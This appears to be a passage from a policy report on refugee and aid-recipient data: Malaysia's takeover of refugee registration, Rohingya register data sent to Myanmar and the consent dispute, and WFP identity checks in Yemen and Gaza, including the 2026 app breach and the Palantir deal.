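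By July 2025 the Malaysian government wanted its own refugee register. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said that UNHCR took too long to share data and that fake UNHCR cards were circulating (Malay Mail, 2025). Officials had already recorded the biometrics of nearly 37,000 people in immigration detention. The new register, known by its Malay initials DPP, started in January 2026. Its card is to be the only recognised refugee document, and UNHCR is to deal only with resettlement.

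In July 2026 Malaysia's cabinet ordered UNHCR to stop registering people. A deputy minister said the DPP would let Malaysia verify and monitor refugees "without relying on the records of any foreign entities" (Yusof (2026), *Malaysia's refugee registration halt risks 'ultimate disaster' for new arrivals*). On 18 November UNHCR confirmed that it had stopped registering and documenting people, and said it fully supported the government's efforts and would provide technical advice (AsiaOne (2026), *UNHCR halts refugee registration in Malaysia*). UNHCR had evidently supplied some data before then, though it is unclear how much. The head of immigration said in June that his department was "no longer relying solely" on UNHCR's data (Malay Mail (2026)).

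Malaysia has a reasonable argument for registering refugees itself. Most countries decide for themselves who may stay, and a UNHCR card never gave anyone legal status in Malaysia. Human Rights Watch's *Malaysia New Refugee Registration System Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to refugees, the authorities detained people who held one. A state card backed by a refugee law would protect refugees better, but Malaysia has no such law and has not published the directive that lets them stay. Holders of an earlier government card, introduced in 2022, told Human Rights Watch that arrests and deportations had continued.

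Malaysia halted UNHCR registration while the DPP was still unavailable outside detention centres, according to Asylum Access Malaysia, a legal aid group (Aliran's *Refugee protection at risk as Malaysia halts UNHCR registration*). An asylum seeker who arrives now and stays out of detention may therefore have no way to register with either UNHCR or the government. She also loses the subsidised medical care that came with a UNHCR card, according to a refugee group writing in Malaysiakini's *UNHCR registration suspension causing fear and uncertainty* (2026). Iraq kept UNHCR's registration running while its ministry issued the new cards, and Malaysia could have done the same.

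UNHCR's position helps explain its mild public response. It needs the Malaysian government's permission to stay in the country, and the government has kept it out of immigration detention centres since 2019, so it cannot check how officials there decide who is a refugee.

### Can refugees hold UNHCR to account?

A refugee who thinks UNHCR has mishandled her data cannot sue it. Article 105 of the UN Charter and a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities protect the agency from national courts, and Loiselle notes that this immunity is usually interpreted as absolute. Citizens have better remedies against their own governments. People in India, Mauritius, Kenya and Jamaica went to court over national biometric identity systems. Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down the country's system, while judges in the other three let the systems continue but limited what data the state could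 collect, who could see it or how long the state could keep it.

UNHCR's immunity also protects refugees. The 1946 convention makes UN archives inviolable, so a judge in a host country cannot order UNHCR to open its files to the police. If UNHCR lost that protection, governments that now have to negotiate for data might get a court order instead.

UNHCR's internal remedies are weak. It has a data protection officer at headquarters and a data controller in each country, usually the head of the local office. Loiselle found that, at least until recently, neither handled individual complaints. The main route is the Inspector General's Office, which investigates staff misconduct. Its investigations can lead to disciplinary penalties but not to compensation or a corrected record. According to the Iraqi help site, refugees may report concerns about their data to this office, but it has no authority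 over requests for protection or assistance. A refugee who lost aid because of a wrong entry could therefore see a staff member disciplined without getting the aid back.

The 2022 policy provides for a Personal Data Protection Review Committee to review decisions by local officials. Loiselle thinks the committee could give refugees an additional and independent remedy once it exists. The 1946 convention obliges the UN to provide suitable ways of settling private disputes, so a committee with power to order corrections and deletions would fit existing law and leave the UN's immunity intact. It would help most while UNHCR holds the only copy of a record, because only the Kenyan government can correct a Kenyan teenager's record in the national register, even if the committee tells UNHCR to correct its own.

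## The Rohingya register and the lists sent to Myanmar

Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent at least 830,000 names of Rohingya refugees to Myanmar, the country they had fled. Much of the data came from a register Bangladesh kept jointly with UNHCR. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. A 1982 law effectively denies them citizenship, so most are stateless and have few papers to show where they lived. More than 720,000 crossed into Bangladesh in the year after August 2017, when Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations.

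### From the repatriation deal to the joint register

Bangladesh and Myanmar signed an arrangement to send the refugees back on 23 November 2017, while people were still arriving. Myanmar made identity checks a precondition, according to Arab News' *UN, Bangladesh start joint ID verification of Rohingya refugees* (2018). According to Human Rights Watch's 2021 investigation, the main source for what followed, Bangladesh would vet refugees and send their details to Myanmar, which would decide who had lived there. A further agreement let the governments use data from UN agencies "for reference", and its annex was a form asking for extensive personal details.

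Bangladesh had only some of those details. Its home ministry had registered individuals with biometrics, while UNHCR and the government's refugee commissioner had counted 825,265 people by family. In January 2018 UNHCR and the government signed an agreement that let them merge the two datasets. An official quoted in Dhaka Tribune's *Govt signs agreement with UNHCR to exchange info about Rohingyas* (2018) explained the agreement by citing UNHCR's part in the repatriation process. According to UNHCR's *Operational Update* (2018), Bangladesh needed UNHCR's approval to pass the data to a third party or to use it for anything except assistance and identification.

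The merged records still lacked information that Myanmar's form required. UNHCR's independent evaluation of its work noted that the lists would need more detail about each family and its place of origin. The joint registration that began in June 2018 collected this information. In April 2018, UNHCR had signed a separate agreement with Bangladesh on voluntary return, which covered data sharing and checks that returnees were willing to go (BenarNews' *UN, Bangladesh Sign MoU on Rohingya Repatriation*).

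### At the registration desk

Clerks photographed refugees, scanned the irises and fingerprints of everyone over 12, and asked about relatives and home villages. Each person over 12 then received a plastic Smart Card, which for many was the first identity document of their own. At UNHCR's urging, it carried a commitment that nobody should force the holder to return to Myanmar. Refugees needed the card to get food, health care and other services in the camps.

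The clerk typed the answers into a computer and printed a receipt in English. A box on the receipt recorded "yes" or "no" to sharing the information with Myanmar's government.

Many refugees distrusted the registration. In November 2018 some of them went on strike, partly because the card listed them as "forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals" and not as Rohingya. They also said in a statement that UNHCR could pass their biometrics to Myanmar, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rohingya Refugees Protest, Strike Against Smart ID Cards Issued in Bangladesh Camps*. Camp leaders told Fortify Rights, a human rights group, that Bangladeshi officers had hit and threatened them to make their blocks accept the cards (Fortify Rights' *Refugees fear forced returns to Myanmar amidst threats, physical assault*). Late that month The Daily Star reported that only 27,000 people had registered. By June 2021 about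 853,000 had, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group*.

Bangladesh began sending names to Myanmar in 2018. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it did not help draw up the lists, but that from 2019 they contained data from the joint registration in what it called analog form, such as thumbprint images. UNHCR counted this format among its safeguards, but it is a weak one because anyone with a scanner and matching software can turn a clear thumbprint image into a biometric template. Nobody has shown that Myanmar did so. By early 2021, Myanmar had cleared about 42,000 people for return, roughly one in 20 of the names it had received.

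### What 24 refugees told Human Rights Watch

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees in the camps of Cox's Bazar district between September 2020 and March 2021. It also spoke to 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers who had observed or taken part in the registration. It sent UNHCR questions and findings in February and April 2021, UNHCR replied on 10 May, and Human Rights Watch published its findings in June.

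Of the 24 refugees, 23 said that staff had told them to register for the Smart Card and had not asked them about sharing their data with Myanmar. One of them, who could read English, found on his receipt, once he was back at his tent, that somebody had marked the data-sharing box "yes". The remaining man said he had been asked and had agreed because he needed the card and did not think he could get it if he refused.

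Myanmar had cleared 21 of the 24 refugees for return before they learned that their names were on a list. All 21 hid in other camps for fear that Bangladesh would force them back. Twelve were added to the lists in 2019, when the data came from the joint registration. The other nine names may have come from Bangladesh's earlier records, in which case no question from a UNHCR clerk would have kept them off the list.

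The testimony of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed establishes that some clerks skipped the consent question or asked it so quickly that people missed it. It cannot show whether this happened to 5% of refugees or to 95%. The sample was far from random. Myanmar had cleared seven in eight of those interviewed, against one in 20 of everyone listed, and people in hiding have particular reason to remember the registration badly. Some may have registered at the same few desks, and all were recalling an interview from a year or more earlier. A random sample would have been much stronger evidence, because if clerks had properly asked even half of all refugees, the chance of finding 23 or more out of 24 who had not been asked would be about one in 670,000. Human Rights Watch itself claimed only that UNHCR failed to get informed consent "in some cases".

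UNHCR could probably narrow that range from its own records, which should hold a yes or no for each family. It told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority had agreed, but not how many had refused. If one desk recorded thousands of answers and no refusals while other desks regularly recorded a few, that would suggest that clerks at the first desk were ticking the box themselves.

### UNHCR's reply and its statements in 2018

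UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. Its public reply, UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), gives this account:

- Staff told every family the purpose of the registration, which was mainly protection, documents and aid.
- They asked two separate questions, one about sharing data with aid partners in Bangladesh and one about letting Bangladesh share it with Myanmar.
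- They counselled people individually in their own languages, after an information campaign in the camps, and confirmed each family's answer at least twice before taking a signature.
- Families who refused to share data with Myanmar still registered and received the same assistance.
- The data would establish where refugees had lived and so support their right to return, which they could exercise if and when they chose.

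The agency also told Human Rights Watch that its monitoring had found no harm to refugees from the data sharing, and that most refugees had wanted to go home if conditions allowed. It accepted that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases.

The box on the receipt confirms that the form included a question about Myanmar. It is less certain whether clerks asked refugees the question, and the two sides disagree about whether refugees signed anything. One refugee's account partly supports the agency. He heard a senior UNHCR official tell a community meeting that UNHCR and Bangladesh would share data with Myanmar "in the future, if you agree". But anyone who heard that would have expected to be asked separately later. Another man said that staff promised to ask first and "never came back to us".

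UNHCR was less clear in public in 2018 than in its 2021 reply. Its briefing at the launch, UNHCR (2018), mentioned places of origin and the right to return home voluntarily, but not that Myanmar would receive anyone's data. In September a UNHCR registration officer told a Rohingya radio programme that the card was not associated with repatriation. The officer said Bangladesh would give Myanmar limited information about who people were and which village they came from, but did not mention photographs, thumbprints or checks on who could return. In November, when protesters objected that their data might reach Myanmar, UNHCR's Firas Al-Khateeb said of the data collection, "It is not linked to repatriation" (Eastern Eye's *Bangladesh faces refugee anger over term Rohingya, data collection*). UNHCR later complained that Reuters, which had published the remark, had quoted it selectively.

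These assurances were true of the card, since taking one did not mean agreeing to leave. But the protesters were worried about the data, which Bangladesh did use for repatriation checks. UNHCR distinguishes between checking whether someone is eligible to return and sending them back. The distinction is real, but a frightened family could hardly be expected to make it without help. UNHCR's own handbook on voluntary repatriation warns against linking registration for aid with registration for return, because refugees may think they must accept one to get the other. UNHCR replied that this rule did not cover eligibility checks, though those checks carry the same danger.

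UNHCR may well be right that the card did not depend on the answer. Human Rights Watch did not report any family losing its card after refusing.

UNHCR's claim that it had no role in the lists is harder to reconcile with the January 2018 agreement. If Bangladesh could not transfer the data without UNHCR's approval, either UNHCR approved the transfer or Bangladesh went ahead without it. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it could not release the agreement without the government's permission.

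UNHCR carried out several risk assessments before signing, but not the full data protection impact assessment that its policy requires. According to Human Rights Watch, the assessments do not seem to have considered that Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back to Myanmar in the 1970s and 1990s, with the agency's tacit acceptance.

UNHCR's argument from the right of return is stronger than its account of what happened at the registration desk. It told Human Rights Watch that Myanmar's discriminatory nationality rules had left most Rohingya without proof of where they came from, so somebody had to establish it. It cites the 1951 Refugee Convention, a weak legal source because the Convention refers to a refugee's former habitual residence mainly in deciding who counts as a refugee. Human rights law is a better source because it protects a person's right to enter their own country. Under either source,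 the right belongs to the refugee, which is a reason to let her choose when to send her evidence to the government that drove her out.

### Consent when refusal seems to cost food

The case against the "yes" on the receipt can be set out in steps:

1. Consent is valid only if a person understands what she is agreeing to and can refuse without losing anything.
2. Refugees needed the Smart Card for food and health care.
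3. The clerk who took their data for the card also recorded the answer about Myanmar, in the same interview.
4. Refugees therefore believed that refusing might cost them the card.
5. So their agreement was not valid consent.

The first premise is UNHCR's own. Its 2020 guide on deciding refugee status, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, requires a "genuine choice" and the ability to refuse or withdraw without adverse consequences. Neither side disputes the second premise or, on UNHCR's account, the third. UNHCR disputes the fourth, saying that counsellors had told people they could refuse without consequences. A critic might also say that only a real penalty makes a choice unfree, and there was none. But being able to refuse safely is of little use to a woman who does not know she can.

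The fourth premise is about what refugees believed, so it will be true of some and false of others. It is plausible for a family whose block leader had come back bruised from a meeting about the cards, but false for a man who understood the question, wanted Myanmar to recognise him and gladly said yes.

UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they had discussed no specific risks with refugees before registering them. The agency's guide requires consent to be based on a clear understanding of "the facts, implications and consequences", so by its own standard even willing families were not properly informed. The Rohingya knew far better than any clerk what Myanmar's army could do, but they may not have known that Myanmar might use the details to issue them National Verification Cards, which many Rohingya reject because they believe the cards undermine their claim to citizenship. They also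 could not know how Myanmar would compare names. One refugee told Human Rights Watch that he was on a Myanmar list of suspected militants and had also been cleared for return, which he suspected was a trap.

Withdrawing consent is another problem that better counselling would not have solved. A refugee can ask UNHCR to change her answer, but neither UNHCR nor Bangladesh can make Myanmar delete the data it has already received.

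### Could another legal basis replace consent?

The Geneva rule that voids any renunciation of rights binds occupying powers, not UNHCR, so the agency may rely on a person's consent if it is real. If it is not, UNHCR's data policy lets the agency rely on the person's vital interests or its own mandate. Those grounds justify the card well, because refugees need food and a register stops people from claiming twice.

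The need to protect lives and UNHCR's mandate are both weak justifications for sending the lists to Myanmar. Nobody's life depended on Myanmar receiving refugees' thumbprints in 2019. UNHCR's mandate includes helping refugees go home, which could justify recording their villages while memories were fresh. But UNHCR considered Myanmar unsafe for returns, so no return required Myanmar's check at that time. The agency's confidentiality rule also bars it from sharing individual cases with the country of origin. If it may not share them directly, it is hard to see why its mandate would let it share them through Bangladesh.

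Bangladesh has a legitimate interest in knowing who is on its territory and in negotiating their return. However, UNHCR's *Operational Overview* notes that Bangladesh has no refugee law and manages the camps through directives and letters. Human rights law requires a clear public rule for interfering with privacy, and an unpublished agreement does not provide one. Bangladesh could in any case have negotiated with totals and village names, and sent a person's record only after that person had decided to return.

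That leaves consent as the only basis that fits, provided a different official asks for it on a different day, after the family has received its card and only when return is possible. This would have delayed the lists by years but done the refugees little harm, since organised returns had still not begun in August 2026.

### Verification and registration since 2021

Bangladesh's foreign minister told parliament that by January 2026 Myanmar had checked about 354,751 of the 829,036 names on the lists and recognised 253,964 as former residents, according to BNI's *Bangladesh shares data of over 829,000 Rohingya with Myanmar for repatriation*. After eight years, Myanmar had checked fewer than half the names. By August the number of recognised residents had reached 308,797, but Myanmar said returns would begin only once security in Rakhine improved (Dunya News' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000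 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026)). About 100,000 people had been checked by January without being recognised. If Myanmar has rejected them, they may be worse off than people whose names it never received, because an official decision counts against them.

Two attempts to start returns, in November 2018 and August 2019, failed because refugees refused to go and Bangladesh did not force them. UNHCR can fairly cite this in its defence. But in November 2018 an aid worker saw camp leaders try to round people up and put them on buses, and one refugee said that security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut.

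Bangladesh turns people away at the border. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026) recorded 4,808 people affected in 2025 by incidents related to refoulement, the return of refugees to danger. Malaysia announced that Myanmar had agreed to take back 5,000 refugees living in Malaysia, according to The Star's *Malaysia and Bangladesh want solutions. Is Myanmar ready for Rohingya return?* (2026). Since UNHCR has stopped registering people in Malaysia, outsiders will find it harder to check that these refugees are willing to return.

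In January 2025 UNHCR and Bangladesh began biometric identification of new arrivals. The government also wanted wider access to the register, chiefly so that its Election Commission could find refugees who had enrolled as Bangladeshi voters. Rohingya Khobor's *Rohingya Reject UNHCR-Bangladesh Biometric Data Agreement, Fear Persecution* (2025) reported that refugees objected. In August 2025 the commission complained that it still had no access. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* now describes a new government database, due to start in 2026, that will be open to the commission, the passport office, the telecoms regulator, and the home and foreign ministries, among others.

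Fingerprint searches of this kind put Bangladeshi citizens at risk, as they did Kenyans whose fingerprints were in the refugee database. Suppose a million citizens apply to vote, and the commission compares each with a million refugee records. At one false match in 100 million comparisons, about 10,000 citizens would wrongly appear to be Rohingya. At one in 100 billion, about ten would. The commission should therefore check a birth certificate after a match rather than treat the match as proof.

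The new arrangement has also changed the consequences of refusal. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* warns that refusing to let the agency and government process personal data "may lead to deregistration" and the loss of aid. This warning concerns the register itself and does not contradict the 2018 promise, which covered only sharing data with Myanmar. UNHCR adds that Bangladesh has given assurances that it will not pass the data to Myanmar, and that any sharing would have to wait until conditions are safe and each refugee has made an informed decision to return. This condition is right, and Human Rights Watch asked for something close to it in 2021. But the foreign ministry, whose minister reports to parliament on the lists, is among the bodies gaining access, so meeting the condition will depend on the ministry's staff keeping their work on the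 register separate from their work on the lists.

### The genocide judgment

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. The Gambia had brought the case in 2019 on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The court had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide. In 2007 it held only that Serbia had failed to prevent the Srebrenica massacre (Amos 2026, *The Court Finally Said the Word*). The judges accepted an estimate that at least 10,000 people had died and found that about 392 villages had been partly or wholly destroyed, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*.

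The court ordered Myanmar to allow displaced Rohingya a safe, voluntary and dignified return to where they lived, to reunite families, and to pay compensation. Myanmar must report within two years on what it has restored and what it proposes to pay, according to *ICJ*, a page by the UN's investigators for Myanmar (IIMM). Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment" (*Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026)).

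The case did not concern the lists. Neither Bangladesh nor UNHCR was a party, and UNHCR's immunity would also keep it out of national courts. It would be unfair to judge a decision made in January 2018 by a verdict almost nine years later, but the danger was already clear, because hundreds of thousands of people had just described it. The court gave formal notice of it on 23 January 2020, when it ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent acts of genocide, and any list that Bangladesh sent after that date went to a government under that order.

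Criticism of the sharing would still hold if the narrow majority were wrong about intent. The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain what happened. Even if Myanmar had driven 700,000 people out to punish them, sending it their photographs and the names of their relatives would still have been dangerous.

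The judgment changes what consent now requires. A refugee who agreed in 2018 did so before any court had ruled on what happened to her village and before she had any right to compensation. Her answer was about checking where she had lived, so nobody can treat it as agreement to return or to a settlement. The Special Advisory Council's *Navigating the Forthcoming ICJ Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), a legal roadmap written before the ruling, advised Bangladesh to tie repatriation to Myanmar's compliance with the judgment.

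The order also gives Myanmar less room to exclude people through verification, because it covers everyone displaced by Myanmar's wrongful acts, not only those Myanmar has recognised. *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the court counted a prolonged inability to return among the circumstances that can make displacement cause serious mental harm. Another eight years of verification would prolong that harm.

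### Using the register to prove residence

Compensation and the return of property will depend on proof of who lived where. Myanmar restricted birth certificates for Rohingya, and the army burned many of their homes, with whatever papers were inside. The register could therefore become some of the best evidence the refugees have.

Suppose a woman claims a plot in Min Gyi, one of the villages whose destruction the court examined in detail. An iris scan can show that she is the person who registered in 2018, but not that she lived in Min Gyi, because the register contains only what she told the clerk. Her claim is stronger if her brother, who registered in another camp on another day, named the same village and parents, and if her former neighbours listed the same families. Software that links records could find such agreement across a million files. If Myanmar ran the same search, it would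 get a map of the surviving families, so a neutral body should run it and release only the answer to each claim.

Myanmar's own checks may be even more useful as evidence. It has recognised 308,797 people as former residents of Rakhine, and will find it awkward to deny this in court later. Even UNHCR's critics have to count this in favour of sharing the lists, since Myanmar would not have made the admission without them. But it does not show that the lists had to be shared this way. Refugees could have chosen whether to submit their details once they had advice and a court to turn to, and the people Myanmar has not recognised would have avoided being exposed for no benefit.

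The UN investigators' own work offers a model. They gave both parties in the case, Myanmar included, 40 detailed witness statements and nine analytical reports, and the judges gave considerable weight to their evidence. They shared information only with the consent of the people who had provided it, after checking that this would put nobody at risk, and blacked out details where necessary. Doing the same for 830,000 people at once would be slow and costly. But claims will arrive over years, and an official could ask each family for permission when the family files its claim.

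## Identity checks for food aid in Yemen and Gaza

In Yemen and Gaza, the dispute was over whether hungry people should have to pass an identity check to get food, whereas the Rohingya lists came from data that refugees had already handed over. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, took a different side each time. In Yemen in 2019, it demanded biometric registration and stopped food deliveries in the capital to force agreement. In Gaza in 2025, it joined the rest of the UN in refusing to work with an Israeli scheme that was to screen people by their faces.

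### What the humanitarian principles require

The UN General Assembly endorsed humanity, neutrality and impartiality as the principles of relief work in 1991, and added independence in 2003. Applied to a queue for flour, they come to roughly this:

| Principle | Meaning | Consequence for an identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Relieve suffering wherever it occurs | Someone without papers, or whom the reader rejects, still eats |
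| Impartiality | Help people according to need alone, the most urgent first | Staff may check that a person is on the list and has not already collected, but not their politics or relatives |
| Neutrality | Take no side in the war | Neither army can use the check to find its enemies |
| Independence | Keep aid apart from other people's political, military or economic aims | The agency controls the list, not a government, donor or supplier |

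The principle of impartiality often supports identity checks. If an official puts his cousins on the list and a widow gets nothing, the food is not going where it is needed, and fingerprinting may be the cheapest way to find out. The principles of neutrality and independence allow fingerprinting but restrict who may hold the prints afterwards.

The principles have some legal weight, although they are not a treaty and no court enforces them against WFP. The Fourth Geneva Convention obliges an occupier to let in impartial organisations, so an agency that let one army search its lists would weaken its claim to entry.

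### Stolen rations in Sanaa

The Houthis, an armed movement from northern Yemen, took the capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and have governed the north as a de facto authority since. From 2015 a Saudi-led coalition bombed them on behalf of the government they had driven out. By 2019 the World Food Programme (WFP) was feeding about ten million Yemenis a month, many of them in Houthi areas. It relied on local partners to hand out the food.

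In December 2018 WFP announced that much of this food was not reaching the people entitled to it. Its monitors had photographed lorries taking supplies away from distribution centres. They had also found rations on sale in the city's markets, and local officials falsifying records and interfering in the choice of recipients. One of the partners had links to the Houthi education ministry. WFP surveyed people entitled to rations and found that only about 40% in Sanaa had received them, and about a third in Saada, the Houthis' home province.

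WFP wanted to enrol recipients biometrically in SCOPE, its platform for registering beneficiaries, managing distributions and tracking results (WFP, *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout*, 2025). SCOPE already held data on 30 million people in 2019, according to Privacy International's *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal*. WFP had begun enrolling people in the parts of Yemen that the recognised government held, and said it needed the same system in the north to be sure who was getting the food.

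Houthi officials refused, saying that WFP had no right under Yemeni law to control biometric data on the population and that foreign intelligence services might obtain it. They also accused WFP of bringing in spoiled food. Some of this was self-serving, since a partner connected to their own ministry had been accused of fraud. But the worry about data had some basis. The coalition's aircraft were bombing Houthi territory, and its leading members, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, were among the largest donors to the aid operation. WFP had also announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with intelligence and military customers, a few months earlier.

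On 20 June 2019 WFP suspended part of its aid, starting in the city of Sanaa. The suspension affected 850,000 people, although WFP kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women. The two sides reached an agreement in early August, and distribution in Sanaa resumed later that month. WFP announced that it would register nine million people in Houthi areas.

If the survey was right about the city as a whole, around 340,000 of the 850,000 people had been getting their rations and 510,000 had not. The suspension took two months of food from the first group in the hope of getting it to the second. WFP could argue that continuing would have meant losing food to thieves indefinitely, and that six months of threats without a suspension had failed. This is a reasonable defence of taking the risk, but it depends on the registration going ahead afterwards.

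### What became of the Yemeni register

The agreement mostly did not lead to biometric registration. Biometric Update's *Report weights transparency and privacy of biometrics for Yemen humanitarian aid*, citing a brief from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reported that WFP had still not launched the biometric system in May 2021. WFP had already halved rations in the north in April 2020 as donors withdrew money. In December 2023 it paused general food distribution there, which affected about 9.5 million people, citing a shortage of funds and the lack of an agreement with the authorities on a smaller programme for the neediest. More than four years after the original agreement, the two sides had still not settled who should receive aid.

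WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) credits the Yemen office with nationwide registration reforms and stronger controls on targeting in 2025. The report also lists Yemen among the countries where WFP relied on its partners' own accounts of their work and had backlogs of unresolved complaints from recipients.

By then the Houthis were detaining UN staff. A WFP employee died in their custody in February 2025, and by early 2026 they held 73 UN workers. In October 2025 Houthi forces entered a UN compound in Sanaa and took phones, computers and servers. Nobody has publicly established whether the servers held data on aid recipients. In January 2026 WFP decided to close its operation in the north by the end of March and lay off its 365 remaining staff there, citing insecurity and lack of funding.

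WFP seems to have had no good place to keep a register of nine million people in northern Yemen. A server in Sanaa would have been exposed to the October raid, much as the Afghan ministries' files were exposed in 2021. Keeping the register in Rome would have protected it from the raid but would not have answered the Houthis' original objection.

### The screened distribution points in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli army proposed the identity checks. Israel stopped all supplies from entering the Strip on 2 March 2025, and in early May it presented a new distribution system to the aid agencies. A few hubs, mostly in the south, would replace the UN's roughly 400 distribution points. Private American contractors would guard the hubs, with Israeli troops further out. Israel said that Hamas was stealing aid and living off the proceeds, and that the new system would keep food from Hamas members. UN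 officials said the proposal made facial recognition a condition of receiving aid.

The UN and most large aid agencies refused to take part. Their officials objected that the army would be using food to screen civilians for military purposes, which would violate neutrality, and that having only a few hubs in the south would push people to leave the north. They also thought the plan was not impartial, even if no one misused the photographs, because the old, the sick and the wounded could not walk to the hubs or carry a heavy box home.

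How much aid Hamas was stealing is disputed. In an internal analysis, the US aid agency USAID examined 156 reported losses or thefts of American-funded supplies between October 2023 and May 2025 and found no evidence that Hamas had stolen systematically. The agency could not determine who was responsible for many of the incidents, so the analysis does not rule out Israel's claim but gives it little support. Israel said it had intelligence to the contrary.

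The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a new American organisation, ran the scheme instead. Its executive director, Jake Wood, resigned the day before the first site opened in late May, saying the plan could not be carried out in line with the humanitarian principles. The foundation eventually had four sites. By 31 July the UN human rights office had counted 859 people killed near the sites while seeking food, most by the Israeli army. The army said its soldiers had fired warning shots at people who approached them.

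### Cameras without a register

On the opening days many people stayed away, partly because of warnings about biometric screening. But those who went said that nobody asked for their papers and that people took whatever boxes they could reach.

In July two American contractors who had worked at the sites told the Associated Press that cameras filmed the distributions. They said that American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched the footage together in a control room on the Israeli side of the border, and that software compared faces with those of people already of interest. Before it opened, the foundation had promised not to share recipients' personal information with Israel. The foundation and its main contractor denied gathering intelligence.

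These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a site can hand out boxes without registering anyone while someone else searches the video, and a promise by the foundation would not bind the army. The contractors' account is specific and fits the plan Israel presented in May, but it comes from two unnamed people, and no document or software contract has confirmed it. There is not enough evidence to say how many faces the system searched or whether a match ever led to an arrest.

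Fear of the cameras could keep people away from the sites, and because there was no list, food went to whoever was fast and strong enough to get it. A household ration list with only names and a collection day would have served a widow with four children much better.

### The court's opinion of 22 October 2025

The foundation's sites stopped operating when a ceasefire began on 10 October 2025, and the foundation closed permanently in November. Between those dates, the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on what Israel owed to the UN and other relief providers. The judges held unanimously that Israel must ensure the population has the essential supplies of daily life and may not use starvation as a method of warfare. They also held, by ten votes to one, that Israel must agree to relief and facilitate it by all means at its disposal for as long as the population is inadequately supplied. This includes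 relief from the UN, in particular UNRWA, its agency for Palestinian refugees. The court found that Israel had not substantiated its accusation that UNRWA was full of Hamas members.

The opinion does not rule on face recognition, so lawyers have to infer how it applies to screening. Mačák, writing about occupiers in general, argues that aid agencies need not accept terms that go beyond technical checks on consignments and would destroy their impartiality. In extreme cases they may have to withhold cooperation, as the UN did in May. Vetting the people in the queue goes beyond checking consignments, and if it turns away a hungry civilian, it also conflicts with the occupier's duty to feed the whole population.

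Mačák accepts that an occupier may choose how to perform that duty but not that it can hand off the responsibility, so if a private distributor is selective or does too little, the occupier is still in breach. Israel might answer that it performed the duty through the foundation, which by its own count supplied about 187 million meals. That is about two thirds of a meal per person per day for 2.1 million people over the four and a half months that the sites were open. Other food was entering Gaza, but in August the international body that classifies food crises confirmed a famine in Gaza governorate.

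Israel rejected the opinion, which is not binding. The duties that it describes are binding, because they come from treaties and customary law.

### Registering by phone, and registering for a home

Under Resolution 2803, the Security Council's plan for Gaza after the ceasefire, aid is to resume through the UN and the Red Cross and Red Crescent, with none diverted to armed groups. WFP now gives food or cash to about 1.6 million people a month. They sign up through a phone app, which WFP promotes as a quicker replacement for in-person registration that also checks for duplicates.

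The app seems to work without biometrics, but it collects a lot of other personal information. Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), a statement by digital rights groups and academics, lists names, dates of birth, every family member's identity number, pregnancies, disabilities, the family's current location and the date it last moved. More than two million people, nearly everyone in Gaza, have registered. Registration requires an identity number from the population registry, which Israel controls.

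On 14 May 2026 intruders got into the app's data. Antoniuk's *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* reports WFP's statement that the breach exposed information on about 600,000 households, including names, identity numbers, phone numbers and neighbourhoods. With two million people registered, the breach may well have exposed the whole register. WFP told the people affected 17 days later, on 31 May, in a Telegram message. An anonymous whistleblower, whose account The African Mirror republished from The New Humanitarian, said that an outside expert had warned WFP about the weakness two days before the breach, and that the cybersecurity team in Rome had then declared it fixed. WFP said it knew of no misuse of the data and has not said who the intruders were.

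This register is unsafe even without fingerprints, because a list of who lives where, updated each time a family flees, is valuable to an army even if it contains no photographs of faces. Access Now wants WFP to keep the app shut until it has completed a full risk assessment, but also says that no safeguard may delay aid. WFP could meet both demands only by distributing food another way, such as with paper lists kept by each neighbourhood. These would be slower to use and easier to cheat, but a thief would have to steal them one at a time.

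Permanently closing the register would also do harm. In October 2026 WFP announced that a lack of money had forced it to cut food assistance in Gaza by around a third, so half a million people would lose it. Without information on pregnancy, disability or displacement, the choice of who loses aid would be close to random.

The clearest proposal for biometric screening since the ceasefire concerns housing. The Guardian reported in January 2026 on a plan for a community near Rafah, funded by the United Arab Emirates, in the part of Gaza that the Israeli army holds. Residents would have to give biometric data and pass security vetting to get running water, schools and clinics. There is no evidence in this report that anyone has yet been vetted for a house there. If the plan goes ahead, it will apply to shelter the condition that the UN rejected for food. An occupier must provide both as far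 as it can.

### WFP and Palantir

WFP refused to let an army screen its recipients, but its critics say it let a military contractor, Palantir, see its work. Palantir started a pilot with WFP in 2017, which in 2019 became a free-of-charge agreement reportedly worth about $45 million, according to Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from campaigners. WFP also paid the company about $2.5 million for related support between 2017 and 2024.

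The software, Foundry, combines records from separate systems so that staff can search and analyse them together. WFP was buying three million tonnes of food a year at the time, and it argued in 2019 that even small gains in efficiency would save a great deal at that scale. WFP used Foundry to build DOTS, a system that tracks where food is, which route it takes and what is delaying it. Most of WFP's supply chain now runs through DOTS.

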